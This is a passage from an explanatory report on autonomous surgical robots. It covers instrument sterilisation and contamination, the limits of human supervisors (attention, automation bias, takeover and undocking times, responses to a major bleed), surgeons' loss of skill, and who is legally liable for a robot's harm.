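A machine that wasn't designed for surgery doesn't fit this scheme. In the pig operations with a teleoperated humanoid, Liang and colleagues kept the field sterile by pulling gloves over the robot's arms. They say this falls short of what human surgery requires, and that current commercial humanoids have no parts that can go through a steam steriliser. They suggest transparent drapes, provided the sensors still work underneath. That could be difficult, because the robot located the trocars by reading printed markers with a camera in its head, and a crease in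 front of the lens could shift the estimated positions. A full drape might also trap heat in a robot that already overheated.

### Heat, moisture and sensors

Steam kills microorganisms only if it is hot enough for long enough. *Steam Sterilization*, from the US public health agency CDC, gives two common minimums for wrapped equipment: 30 minutes at 121°C in a steriliser where steam pushes the air out, and 4 minutes at 132°C in one that pumps the air out first. *Evaluation of microbial occurrence in reusable robotic instruments for minimally invasive surgery* (Pelzer, van der Zwet and colleagues, 2024) describes a Dutch hospital that sterilises its robotic instruments at 134°C for 5 minutes and 18 seconds.

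Plain steel forceps tolerate this well, but sensors and electronics often don't. Repeated heating can loosen the glue around a lens and let in moisture, which fogs the picture. Moisture can also corrode electrical contacts and crack the insulation on cables. Many force sensors measure tiny stretches in a piece of metal, so if the metal or its glue shifts, the sensor may register a force when nothing is touching it. Engineers can seal and recalibrate such parts, and the da Vinci 5 already has instruments that measure force, so the problem can be solved, though at some expense.

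Hospitals sterilise heat-sensitive devices at low temperatures. CDC's *Sterilization* (2008) lists ethylene oxide gas, in use since the 1950s, and newer systems based on hydrogen peroxide, peracetic acid or ozone. Ethylene oxide is toxic, so equipment has to air for hours afterwards. Hydrogen peroxide is much faster but does not easily reach the far end of a long, narrow tube. STERIS's *Robotic Instrument Reprocessing*, a manufacturer's sales page, advertises a steriliser that processes two da Vinci cameras in 30 minutes.

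A surgeon can allow for a slightly hazy camera or ask for another, but a policy may not be able to cope with the haze. The rabbit robot's phase predictor stopped working when the team changed the endoscope, and a hundred sterilisations also change a camera somewhat. Small measurement errors can matter too. Uncorrected sensor delays spoiled the lifting step in Yee and colleagues' simulation, though they had raised the depth error only from about 1.4 mm to 2.7 mm. That is indirect evidence about ageing sensors, but developers would be wise to test a policy with worn instruments as well as new ones.

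SRT-H's instrument-mounted cameras would be a further problem, because in a patient they would have to survive the steriliser every time.

Manufacturers limit how often hospitals may reuse robotic instruments, and the older da Vinci Si instruments that Pelzer and colleagues studied have a limit of ten patients each. One reason is that wear makes instruments harder to clean. Relias Media's *Investigators Find Connections Between Surgical Tool Design, Reuse, and Contamination* describes an experiment on ordinary instruments in which microscopic uncleaned patches grew over 20 rounds of use and hand cleaning, until bacteria could form a lasting film on them. Healthcare Purchasing News (2020) warns that leftover soil can also cause malfunctions, and that electric current bakes tissue onto the metal as char. The software controlling an autonomous robot must have learned to notice a stiff wrist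 joint and push a little further, as a surgeon would.

### What remains after cleaning

Staff have to clean an instrument before they sterilise it, because dried blood and tissue can shield bacteria from the steam. Robotic instruments are hard to clean because the thin wires that move the tip draw fluid into a long shaft, and staff can't take a da Vinci instrument apart to clean inside it. Saito, Fukatsu and colleagues (2019), in *Issues in reprocessing of instruments for robotic surgery*, measured 28.3 mg of protein inside used instruments, compared with 1.4 mg on the jaws. More than 90% of the protein was inside, where staff couldn't see it or brush it off.

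The best-known comparison of robotic and ordinary instruments is *Challenging Residual Contamination of Instruments for Robotic Surgery in Japan* (2016). Researchers at the University of Tokyo Hospital cleaned used instruments in the normal way, then extracted the remaining protein three successive times. Robotic instruments released 650, 550 and 530 micrograms (µg). The Hospitalist reports that 24 robotic and 40 ordinary instruments were tested, and that the ordinary ones released 16, 17 and 17 µg.

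After cleaning, the robotic instruments carried about 35 times as much protein in total as ordinary ones. Most of the gap existed before cleaning, since a separate set of robotic instruments had 13 times as much protein as ordinary ones after surgery. Cleaning removed 97.6% of the protein from the robotic instruments and 99.1% from the ordinary ones, so the share left on the robotic instruments was nearly three times as large.

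The ordinary instruments came from open operations, not keyhole ones. In a letter to the journal under the same title, von Landenberg, Cole and colleagues (2017) also objected that the researchers had not allowed for the much larger surface of a robotic instrument, most of which never enters the patient. They added that protein on an instrument is not the same as an infection. Wounds usually become infected with bacteria from the patient's own skin, and two randomised trials had found no more infections after robotic than after open surgery.

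Studies of ordinary keyhole instruments give a less lopsided picture, though they used different tests:

- *Beyond single-use*, a review, cites a study that found protein on 25% of the instruments in keyhole surgery trays.
- *A comparative study on the cleaning efficacy of a pulsed vacuum cleaning* and disinfection device found no protein on 93.25% of 400 rigid endoscopic instruments in its control group, and none on 98.75% of the 400 cleaned with the new device.
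- *Multicenter comparative study of three “non-destructive” methods of detecting the cleanliness* of da Vinci instruments tested 66 of them at three Chinese hospitals after cleaning, and 61 (92%) passed a protein test.

Robotic instruments did about as well as the control group's keyhole instruments on a pass-or-fail swab and rinse test, but swabbing and rinsing can miss material trapped around the wires. In *Contamination and surface damage on reprocessed robotic system surgical instruments*, Costa, Whiteley and colleagues used a destructive test on the working ends of instruments from an Australian hospital, after their tenth use and a full round of cleaning and steam sterilisation. Every sample had protein on it, with an average of 33 µg per square centimetre, about five times the action level in an international standard. Some instruments had also corroded. The results are preliminary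 and come from instruments at the end of their permitted life.

Pelzer and colleagues tested whether anything on the instruments was alive, which is more useful to know. They took 20 da Vinci instruments that had each been used in nine patients, cleaned and sterilised them, flushed them with water, removed the tips, and tried for 14 days to grow bacteria from the water and the tips. Nineteen instruments produced no growth, and one produced a single colony of a common skin bacterium on one plate, which the team attributed to laboratory contamination. The team sometimes sees soil inside instruments that they break open, and these results suggest that the soil is sterile.

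This is reassuring, but even with no live microorganisms found on 20 instruments, the true contamination rate could be as high as 14%, or 22% if the one colony was real. The test may also miss bacteria, because two of the four instruments that the team tested straight after surgery, without any cleaning, grew nothing either. The hospital had also added a 20-minute ultrasonic wash that the manufacturer didn't require, so a hospital without one might get worse results.

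### One chance in a million

The usual standard for surgical equipment is a sterility assurance level of one in a million, which means an item has at most that chance of still carrying a living microorganism. Nobody could confirm this by testing finished instruments, because by the rule of three it would require testing about three million of them and finding none contaminated.

Engineers rely on a physical regularity instead. At a constant temperature, each equal stretch of time kills 90% of the microorganisms still alive. If N₀ is the number at the start and D is the time needed to kill 90%, the expected number left after time t is

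N = N₀ × 10^(−t/D)

Suppose a package holds a million unusually heat-resistant bacterial spores and D is 2 minutes. After 12 minutes, the expected number of survivors is one. After 24 minutes, it is one in a million, which is the required level and lies within the 30-minute minimum at 121°C. Technicians can place spores where steam is least able to reach, check that half a cycle kills them all, and then run the full cycle on real equipment. Few instruments carry close to a million such spores, so this leaves a large margin.

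The formula applies only to surfaces the steam reaches. Pelzer and colleagues had expected worse results because da Vinci instruments have an open connection from the jaws into the shaft and a plastic housing that conducts heat poorly. They knew of no method, from the manufacturer or in the international standards, for checking whether a finished robotic instrument is sterile.

### Whether a robot could earn the same trust

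Surgeons cannot see whether their instruments are sterile. They trust the sterilization process because someone has validated it, showing in advance that it works under the worst conditions it is likely to meet. Validation might seem to give patients the same reason to accept an unsupervised robot.

The comparison with sterilization does defeat the objection that nobody should depend on a life-critical process without a person watching it, since nobody watches bacteria die. But it doesn't provide the evidence a robot would need. The one-in-a-million figure comes from extending a known curve far beyond what can be tested, and there is no such curve for surgical errors. If a robot cuts the wrong duct in 1% of operations, no formula predicts how much extra training would reduce that to 0.001%, so its developers would have to measure the rate by counting errors over many operations.

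Patients also vary far more than trays of forceps do. A technician can test a steriliser at the spot in the load that steam reaches last, and a pass there is a good guide to the next load, but nobody can identify the hardest abdomen a robot will meet and test it on that. A steriliser also records temperature, time and pressure, the conditions that kill microbes, so a normal record is strong evidence that the cycle worked. But a robot can clip the main bile duct by mistake while its record shows only smooth movements and moderate force. If a steriliser cycle fails, staff can hold the load back and run it again before it touches anyone.

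Engineers could validate some of a robot's functions as they would a steriliser, by testing them at their extremes. These include a limit on force and a check that a clip has closed fully. There is no equivalent test for the robot's judgement about anatomy.

Even for instruments, guaranteeing sterility depends on people following the process. Roth reports in *Cleaning of robotic instruments* that most devices used with surgical robots need cleaning by hand first, which can take up to 15 minutes per device.

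### What staff notice during the operation

A sterile instrument can become contaminated at any time after it leaves its packet. Staff watch for this constantly, mostly without any equipment to help them:

| What staff notice | What they do | Automated? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone's bare arm or an unsterile lamp touches a drape | Change the drape or cover the spot | No |
| A drape tears on a moving arm | Stop the arm and replace or patch the drape | No |
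| An instrument falls on the floor | Open another one | No |
| A swab is missing from the final count | Search for it, if necessary with an X-ray | Partly; some hospitals use swabs with barcodes or radio tags |
| A packet is wet or torn | Reject it | No, though sterilisers record their own cycles |
| An instrument has reached its limit of uses | Replace it | Yes; da Vinci instruments carry a chip that counts |

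"No" here means that hospitals do not routinely use such a system. Some of these tasks look feasible for software. A camera above the table could track hands and drapes, and a false alarm would do little harm because changing a glove takes a minute. Detecting contact would be harder, since a sleeve brushing a drape looks much like one passing just in front of it, and a small tear may be hidden under a fold. The policies in the animal experiments would not help with any of these tasks, because their cameras pointed at the tissue and did not show the drapes or the floor.

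Nurses also help keep the operating field sterile. One nurse at the table usually hands over the instruments and counts the swabs, and another fetches supplies. If both stayed, someone would still be there to catch most lapses in sterility. Sterility is therefore a strong reason to keep a trained nurse in the room, but a weak reason to keep a surgeon. A robot might slightly improve sterility, because fewer people would be leaning over the wound.

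### The deaths in Chhattisgarh

A surgeon's presence doesn't guarantee clean surgery either. On 8 November 2014, one surgeon performed keyhole tubal sterilisation on 83 women within a few hours at a government camp in the Indian state of Chhattisgarh. More than a dozen women died after surgery at this camp and others in the district that week. None of the 9,475 women in the American study died.

Inquiries found that the camp had broken official standards. It took place in a disused private hospital, and the surgeon reportedly used a single laparoscope for all the women. National guidelines allowed a surgical team to do 30 such operations a day with three laparoscopes, so that staff had time to disinfect each one between patients.

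The cause of the deaths is still in dispute. Early post-mortem findings suggested blood poisoning, which dirty instruments could have caused. State officials and the surgeon instead blamed the antibiotic tablets the women took home, which the officials said contained zinc phosphide, a rat poison. People who took the tablets without having surgery also reportedly fell ill, which supports this explanation, but the surgeon and the officials responsible for the camp had reasons to prefer it. Poor hygiene and bad tablets could both have contributed.

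Whatever killed the women, the camp is a warning about using robots to do more operations. A robot that never tires could make it easier to schedule 83 women in a day, but it would not speed up the cleaning. If each woman needed two reusable robotic instruments and each instrument took 15 minutes to clean by hand, staff would have more than 40 hours of cleaning to do before sterilising. The robot's software could help by blocking each operation until someone had scanned a fresh set of instruments with a complete steriliser record. That would stop a hurried team from reusing an instrument without sterilising it, but not from rushing the brushing beforehand.

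## What human supervisors can and cannot do

In every autonomous robot experiment described so far, people watched and could step in. A supervisor protects the patient only by staying attentive, recognising the error and taking over in time. Researchers have tested all three abilities, but mostly in people who were driving cars or reading scans rather than performing surgery.

### Attention when little goes wrong

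People find it hard to watch for rare events. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues, 2025) similarly concludes from research on self-driving cars that people are poor at long periods of inactive monitoring and usually trust the automation too much.

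It is easier to keep watching an operation than a clock, because the picture keeps changing and a surgeon knows which moments are dangerous. But the surgeon would also have to stay alert through hundreds of uneventful operations, and there appears to be no published measurement of how well surgeons do that with an autonomous robot.

The nearest evidence comes from teleoperated surgery. *Robotic Surgery from a Gynaecological Oncology Perspective* surveyed 152 cancer surgeons and trainees in 35 countries, and 32% agreed that robotic surgery made them less aware of what was happening during the operation than keyhole surgery did. Those with more robotic experience were less likely to agree. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* describes surgeons who become so absorbed in the console picture that they block out the rest of the room. It also reports that staff at the table can disengage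 because the robot leaves them less to do. A surgeon supervising an autonomous robot would be in much the same position as those staff.

An attentive supervisor still has to judge when to step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people supervised a robot moving among obstacles and could redirect it. Novices stepped in earlier than experts, who waited until the robot had reached an obstacle but then steered it away from failure more effectively. Waiting is reasonable when the worst outcome is a detour, but a surgeon who waits while scissors close on the wrong duct will be too late to prevent the injury. A robot that corrects itself could encourage waiting. SRT-H corrected itself about six times per operation, so its supervisors would learn that most odd movements cause no harm.

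Closer human involvement can help, but it can also slow the work. *Communication Modalities for Supervised Teleoperation in Highly Dexterous Tasks* (2017) reports two surgical experiments in which a simple straight incision went best with minimal supervision. More complex tasks went better but took longer when the operator was more engaged. Automating a side task can also free some of the surgeon's attention. In *A neurotechnological aid for semi-autonomous suction in robotic-assisted surgery*, people finished a task faster and with less mental effort when software controlled the suction tool than when they controlled it themselves.

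### Accepting the machine's mistakes

A supervisor can look directly at an error and still accept it because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's output despite contrary evidence, or to do nothing because the computer gave no warning.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

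The effect was much smaller in another experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, where wrong feedback lowered accuracy in reading X-rays by 4.8 percentage points overall and 9.6 among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4. Participants gave their own answers before seeing any feedback, which may have made them less likely to be misled. The experiments differed in other ways too, but it would take little effort to have a supervising surgeon name the duct before the screen displays the software's label.

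Surgeons also show some tendency to judge AI advice too favourably. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study in which surgeons rated the answers of five language models to 15 complex heart-surgery cases. After seeing experts' answers, the surgeons changed 7.57% of their ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59% the other way, so they had been too generous about three times as often as too harsh. Most of their ratings did not change.

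In all three studies, people judged images or text, and none did so during an operation. A surgeon watching a robot has more information, because they can see when an instrument is badly aimed. But mistaking the main bile duct for the gallbladder's duct means misjudging an image, so the results probably apply to that error. According to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, hospitals can reduce automation bias but not reliably remove it, and heavy workload, complex tasks and time pressure make it worse.

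### How long a takeover takes

People who have stopped watching must first work out what is going on when they take over. Levendovics and colleagues cite takeover times of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds for drivers when there is no immediate danger. In their own experiment, they turned a da Vinci console into a driving simulator. Fifteen drivers typed text messages until an alarm sounded, three seconds before the car would reach a pedestrian.

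The driving times apply only loosely to surgery. A surgeon would presumably not be texting, and a surgical robot can often hold still while the surgeon looks. But the surgeon has to understand both the anatomy and the robot's last few movements, and has to line up the hand controls with the instruments before moving them. The da Vinci console has a sensor that detects whether the user's head is in the viewer. Developers could use it to block a dangerous step when the surgeon's head is out of the viewer, but it cannot detect whether the surgeon is paying attention to the image.

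If the robot has broken down or the patient needs open surgery, staff also have to undock the robot, which means removing the instruments and moving the arms away. *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery* (Hübler, Hensel and colleagues, 2026) timed this in a simulated cardiac arrest. Six full theatre teams worked in three rounds on a mannequin attached to a real robot. Undocking took an average of 20.8 seconds with da Vinci and 41.0 seconds with Hugo. The time from the start of the emergency to the first chest compression fell from 58 seconds in the first round to 32 in the third, which was unannounced and took place three to five months later. One untrained team needed 106 seconds.

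Other hospitals were slower at first. *When seconds matter* (Büdeyri, Ramspott and colleagues, 2026) describes one that used drills to cut emergency undocking from three minutes to 40 seconds. *Simulated life-threatening emergency during robot-assisted surgery* (Huser, Müller and colleagues) describes a simulation in which staff pulled the trocars out of the patient but left them attached to the robot, and so couldn't move the robot away.

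Opening the abdomen takes longer. In *The value of open conversion simulations during robot-assisted radical prostatectomy*, Zattoni, Guttilla and colleagues staged 20 emergencies in which a team had to switch from robotic to open surgery on a mannequin. The switch took 131 seconds on average, and the middle half of the times fell between 90 and 201 seconds. By the last simulation, the team made no errors and took 55.2% less time than at the start. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* adds that 70% of the errors came from doing things in no clear order, and that conversions with more errors took longer. Each of these teams had a surgeon in the room. A hospital where robots usually worked alone would need the same drills for an event its staff rarely saw.

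### A major bleed under five arrangements

Bleeding from a large vessel severely tests supervision, because the patient can die within minutes and somebody has to intervene by hand. Such bleeding is rare. An MDedge article gives the usual estimate of 0.5 great-vessel injuries per 1,000 keyhole operations, and cites studies in which 8% to 17% of patients with a major vessel injury died. A Finnish study cited in *Laparoscopic Major Vascular Injuries Report of Two Cases and Review* found only 0.1 vascular injuries per 1,000. Most occur during entry into the abdomen, but *Non-trocar related major retroperitoneal bleeding during laparoscopic appendectomy* (Kaafarani, D'Achille and Graham, 2011) reports one that happened later in a routine operation.

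The iliac arteries supply the legs, and the right one lies just below the navel, where surgeons often place the first trocar. *Autologous blood resuscitation for large animals in a research setting* measured a flow of 201 ml a minute through the iliac artery of pigs weighing 50 to 60 kg. If a person's artery bled at that rate, the loss would be:

- about 440 ml in the 131 seconds of an average simulated conversion
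- about 2 litres, or 40% of an adult's blood, in ten minutes
- about 4.6 litres, or nearly all of it, in 23 minutes

MDedge reports a study of women with vascular injuries in which a vascular surgeon stepped in after an average of 23 minutes. Another surgeon was already there during those operations and could press on the vessel.

The calculation is rough because the pigs' arteries were intact. A severed artery may bleed faster at first because the blood no longer has to pass through the small vessels of the leg. The bleeding then slows as blood pressure falls. Actual losses vary widely. In *Major Intraoperative Complications During Minimally Invasive Esophagectomy*, blood loss from 41 vascular injuries during the keyhole abdominal part of operations on the gullet averaged 1,240 ml and ranged from 50 to 8,100 ml. Surgeons converted 18 of these operations to open surgery.

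The table applies this test to five arrangements. The times for a surgeon in the room come from the simulations, and the other entries are inferences from who is present and what they can reach.

| Arrangement | Failures someone can catch | Response to a major bleed | Needed on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon at the table | Errors on the camera picture, colliding arms, torn drapes | Presses on the vessel within seconds; can start opening the abdomen once the arms are clear, after about 20 to 40 seconds | Anaesthetist, nurses, open-surgery instruments, blood |
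| Surgeon at a console in the room | Errors on the camera picture; staff report the rest | Presses with the robot's instruments within seconds; about two minutes to convert | The same, plus an assistant at the table |
| Remote surgeon watching one robot | Errors on the camera picture while the connection works | Presses with the robot's instruments if the robot and connection work; cannot open the abdomen | The same, plus someone who can open the abdomen and pack it |
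| Remote surgeon watching several robots | Errors on whichever picture the surgeon is watching | The same, but only when the surgeon is free | The same, plus a second supervisor on call |
| No surgeon | Errors that software or the remaining staff recognise | The robot controls the bleeding itself, or the patient waits for help | Someone who can open the abdomen and pack it, or a surgeon minutes away |

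The person who can open the abdomen does not have to be a fully trained surgeon. Ryan, Shakir and Francis (2026), in *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery*, asked a panel of surgeons, assistants and other specialists from ten countries to vote anonymously on proposed rules over repeated rounds. All 42 who voted on this question agreed that a suitably trained assistant may open the abdomen and pack it with swabs before the console surgeon has scrubbed in. Packing slows the bleeding until someone can repair the vessel. In several African countries, clinicians who are not doctors already perform caesarean sections, so a region short of surgeons might be able to train such clinicians to do this. They would need enough open operations to stay competent.

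The panel's rules also depend on a surgeon to give orders. The surgeon declares the emergency, and 41 of 42 voters agreed that staff should not start removing instruments until the surgeon tells them to. All 40 voters on another rule agreed that an arm holding a bleeding vessel should stay in place until something else controls the bleeding. If no surgeon is watching, the hospital has to authorize someone else who can read the camera picture to decide which arm stays.

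In a cardiac arrest, by contrast, the patient might do almost as well without a surgeon, because the anaesthetist leads the resuscitation and nurses and assistants can undock the robot. A hospital could therefore pass a resuscitation drill and still be unable to save a patient who was bleeding. The response to a bleed also involves staff outside the operating theatre. *Development and Clinical Deployment of the Systematic Urgent Team Response* describes one hospital's drill for massive bleeding during robotic surgery, which involved 29 people, including pharmacists and transfusion laboratory staff.

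### One surgeon for five robots

Remote supervision would reduce the number of surgeons needed only if each surgeon watched several robots. Suppose one surgeon supervises five, and each robot needs attention 5% of the time, independently of the others. At any moment, the chance that none needs attention is 0.95^5, or 77.4%. The chance that exactly one does is 5 × 0.05 × 0.95^4, or 20.4%. Two or more need the surgeon at once about 2.3% of the time, or about 11 minutes in an eight-hour day.

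That figure understates the risk to a patient whose robot needs help. When one robot needs help, the chance that at least one of the other four needs it at the same time is 1 − 0.95^4, or 18.5%. A second supervisor would help a great deal, because three or more robots would need attention at once only 0.12% of the time.

The robots are also unlikely to need the surgeon's attention independently of one another. If all five operations start at eight o'clock, they will reach the dangerous steps at about the same time. A network fault or a bad software update could also affect every robot at once. Suppose each robot needs attention 32% of the time during a busy tenth of the day and 2% of the time otherwise. The average is still 5%, but two or more robots now need the surgeon at once 5.5% of the time.

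Long interruptions are a bigger problem than short ones. If each robot did six appendectomies a day and surgeons had to convert 3.0% of them to open surgery, as in the German records, there would be about one conversion a day among the five robots. A supervisor who left to perform it would leave the other four unwatched, perhaps for an hour. Those robots would have to stop at a safe point, or another surgeon would have to take over.

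Current robots would also need far more than 5% of a surgeon's attention. STAR's operator corrected a third of the stitches in live pigs, and a surgeon told the rabbit robot when each phase began. If each of five robots needed attention 20% of the time, two or more would need it at once 26% of the time.

### Whether surgeons would lose their skill

A supervisor who rarely operates may be out of practice when the robot fails. A surgeon who supervised 200 robotic appendectomies a year and converted 3% of them to open surgery would perform six open operations a year, all on difficult patients. Under the present system, the surgeon would have practised on the easy patients first.

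The best data on skill loss come from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the large bowel and software can mark possible ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a study that measured how often doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, when working without the software. They found them in 28.4% of examinations before their hospitals introduced the software and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

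A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used the software. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before | With software | After removal |
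|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's performance had changed significantly from before to after. A modest loss of skill remains possible, because the data for experienced doctors were compatible with a 24% fall in the odds of finding a growth. The inexperienced doctors also gained experience during the study, which could have hidden some loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even found that doctors who had trained with the software later did better without it, though the study included only six doctors.

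All these doctors kept handling the instrument themselves, and the software helped only with spotting growths. A surgeon supervising a robot would also give up the manual work, so the reassuring results provide little evidence about manual skill. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* sensibly proposes testing whether trainees still perform well once the guidance is removed. Hospitals could apply this test to supervisors too, by requiring regular simulator sessions and a minimum number of operations by hand each year, although this would leave fewer operations for the robot.

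### Decisions before, during and after the operation

Even if a robot performed every movement perfectly, people would still have several decisions to make. *On Healthcare Robots* (2021) lists some that remain as robots become more autonomous, including preparing the patient, positioning the patient relative to the robot, configuring the machine and choosing its task. The table covers the main medical decisions.

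| Decision | Who has to make it | What software might do |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to operate | A surgeon for suspected appendicitis or gallbladder disease; another trained clinician could decide on tubal sterilisation | Estimate the diagnosis and the risk from scans and records |
| Consent | A clinician who understands the operation and the robot | Present information and record the patient's choices |
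| Trocar placement | A surgeon, or a clinician trained specifically for it | Suggest positions; perhaps insert trocars in future |
| Change of plan | A surgeon, who could be remote | Recognise that the findings are unusual and stop |
| Conversion to open surgery | A surgeon, or in an emergency a clinician trained to open and pack the abdomen | Warn early that progress has stalled |
| Aftercare | Nurses and a doctor, with a surgeon available to reoperate | Track temperature, pulse and pain, and raise an alarm |

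Remote surgeons would be most useful when the plan has to change. If the robot finds a healthy appendix and a diseased ovary, and nothing is bleeding, the patient can stay asleep for a few minutes while a surgeon looks at the images. One surgeon could cover many hospitals this way, provided the robot recognised the unusual finding and someone on site could do the new operation. Consent should cover what happens in such cases. It should also cover who will be in the room, since all the patients interviewed for *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* expected their surgeon to be there.

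In a French study of 29,966 gynaecological keyhole operations cited by MDedge, 34.1% of complications arose during set-up, and surgeons missed 28.6% of complications during the operation. A hospital that automated everything except trocar placement and aftercare would therefore still depend on people for much of the patient's safety.

The decision to convert to open surgery is hard to delegate because it has to come early. The American College of Surgeons, writing about chest surgery, advises surgeons to convert before they are forced to. A surgeon on site can open the abdomen as soon as the operation stops making progress. A hospital that has to call in a surgeon may be tempted to let the robot keep operating.

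### Whether a passive supervisor adds any safety

The case against passive supervision is that people who watch reliable machines lose attention, accept the machine's errors and fall out of practice, so a supervising surgeon adds expense but little safety. Supervision could even make patients worse off by falsely reassuring regulators. Suppose a robot makes a dangerous error in 0.5% of operations, and a regulator approves it on the assumption that surgeons will catch 90% of those errors. The expected injury rate is 0.05%. If surgeons catch only 20%, the true rate is 0.4%, and the regulator might never have approved the robot if it hadn't been counting on a supervisor.

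One argument for human supervision is that a supervisor can operate as well as watch. A torn artery or a robot breakdown is easy to notice without close attention, and the anaesthetist may see the blood pressure fall first. Somebody still has to stop the bleeding or finish the operation, and even an inattentive surgeon can do that after an alarm.

Developers can also make the supervisor less passive. The robot could stop before each irreversible step and wait for the surgeon to identify the structure between its instrument's jaws. In a gallbladder removal, this would add only a few pauses. But approval can become a habit. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* warns that repeatedly accepting a system's recommendations can turn active reasoning into passive confirmation. Hospitals could measure the problem by showing supervisors recordings of operations that contained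 errors and counting how many of the errors they catch.

Imperfect supervision is also better than none if the robot stays the same. The very experienced radiologists still rated nearly half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. A surgeon who caught the same share of a robot's dangerous errors in time would almost halve the resulting injuries. But regulators should credit supervisors only with the share of errors they catch in tests.

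The criticism is therefore most convincing for misread anatomy, where a surgeon may see the same misleading picture as the software and accept its reading. It is much weaker for bleeding and equipment failure. In those cases, having the surgeon in the next room might be almost as safe as having them at the console, but if the surgeon were outside the building, the patient could die unless someone else on site could open the abdomen.

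## Who is answerable for harm, and what patients would accept

Suppose a robot removes a patient's appendix with no surgeon present, and its heated instrument burns a nearby loop of bowel without anyone noticing. Three days later the bowel leaks at the burn, and a surgeon opens the abdomen and cuts out the damaged section. The patient survives but loses months of work and wants compensation. Who has to pay depends on what the patient can prove, and that would be different if a surgeon had been operating.

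### What the patient would have to prove

A patient who sues for negligence generally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and harmed them as a result. For a surgeon, the standard is what a reasonably competent surgeon would have done. Even careful surgeons sometimes perforate the bowel, so a perforation alone does not prove negligence. The patient usually needs another surgeon to testify that the defendant did something a competent surgeon would have avoided, such as switching on an electrosurgical instrument without a clear view of its tip.

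Claims against the manufacturer usually rely on product liability. The patient has to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The defect may be a manufacturing fault in a single robot, an unreasonably dangerous design or an inadequate warning. Under strict liability, the manufacturer pays for harm from a defect even if it took all reasonable care.

| Defendant | If a surgeon operated | If the robot operated alone |
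|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | The surgeon operated carelessly | Nobody operated; a doctor may have recommended the robot for an unsuitable patient or missed the leak afterwards |
| Hospital | Its staff were careless, or it let an unqualified surgeon operate | It was careless in choosing the robot, selecting patients, maintaining the machine or arranging for a surgeon to be on call |
| Manufacturer | A defect caused the injury, rather than the surgeon's misuse | A defect caused the injury; the manufacturer has no operating surgeon to blame |

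In many American states, a patient who claims that a robot's design was defective has to identify a safer design that was practical. An obvious choice is the same robot with a surgeon watching. The manufacturer could reply that supervision is a way of using the robot, not part of its design. If so, the patient would have a better claim against the hospital.

Liability would be harder to decide for a robot that is as safe as surgeons. Llarena and colleagues found one bowel injury in every 769 gynaecological keyhole operations. At that rate, a robot doing all 250,000 appendectomies in the United States each year would injure about 325 patients. If courts compared the robot's overall record with surgeons' records, they might find no defect, even when it burned bowel that any competent surgeon would have recognised. The patient would get no compensation for a mistake that would have been negligent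 in a person. If courts instead judged only the movement that caused the injury, the manufacturer might have to pay for errors by a robot that was safer than surgeons overall. No court appears to have decided which test applies to an autonomous surgical robot.

### Whom the manufacturer has to warn

The most relevant American judgment, the Washington Supreme Court's *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* (2017), concerns a teleoperated robot. In 2008, Fred Taylor had his prostate removed with a da Vinci robot, made by Intuitive. His surgeon had removed 80 to 100 prostates by open surgery but only two with the robot, both under another surgeon's supervision. Intuitive advised surgeons to choose patients with a body mass index below 30 and no earlier lower abdominal surgery, and to tilt them steeply head down. Taylor had an index of 39 and had undergone three lower abdominal operations, and because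 of his weight the surgeon did not tilt him steeply.

During the operation Taylor's rectum tore. The surgeon converted to open surgery and a colleague repaired the tear, but Taylor became incontinent, could no longer walk unaided and died about four years later. His widow settled with the surgeon and the hospital, which left Intuitive as the only defendant. The jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning the surgeon. However, the Washington Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not told the jury that Intuitive also had to warn the hospital.

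Intuitive had relied on the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a drug or medical device maker can meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, who knows them and can explain the risks. The court held that a surgeon is not an intermediary between the manufacturer and the hospital, because the hospital has its own duty to decide who may use the robot. Taylor's hospital let surgeons use the robot unsupervised after two supervised operations, although experts testified that surgeons need 150 to 250 to become confident. A hospital that knew the risks might have demanded more practice. The court also ruled that strict liability applies to inadequate warnings, so the new jury would not have to find that Intuitive had been careless.

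Justice Madsen, dissenting, agreed that Intuitive had to warn the hospital but argued that only the hospital could sue if Intuitive failed to. Miller (2017), in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers’ Duty to Warn*, called the decision an unwarranted expansion of the law. The law firm Morrison Foerster expected few other states to follow it, which is plausible because the majority relied partly on the wording of a Washington statute that requires warnings "with the product".

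This reasoning would matter more for a robot working alone, because the hospital would be both its buyer and its user. The doctor who recommended the operation might still count as a learned intermediary, but would control none of the robot's movements. Some warnings would also become useless. A manufacturer can tell a surgeon to keep the heated tip in view, but if nobody were watching, the manufacturer would have to build that precaution into the software.

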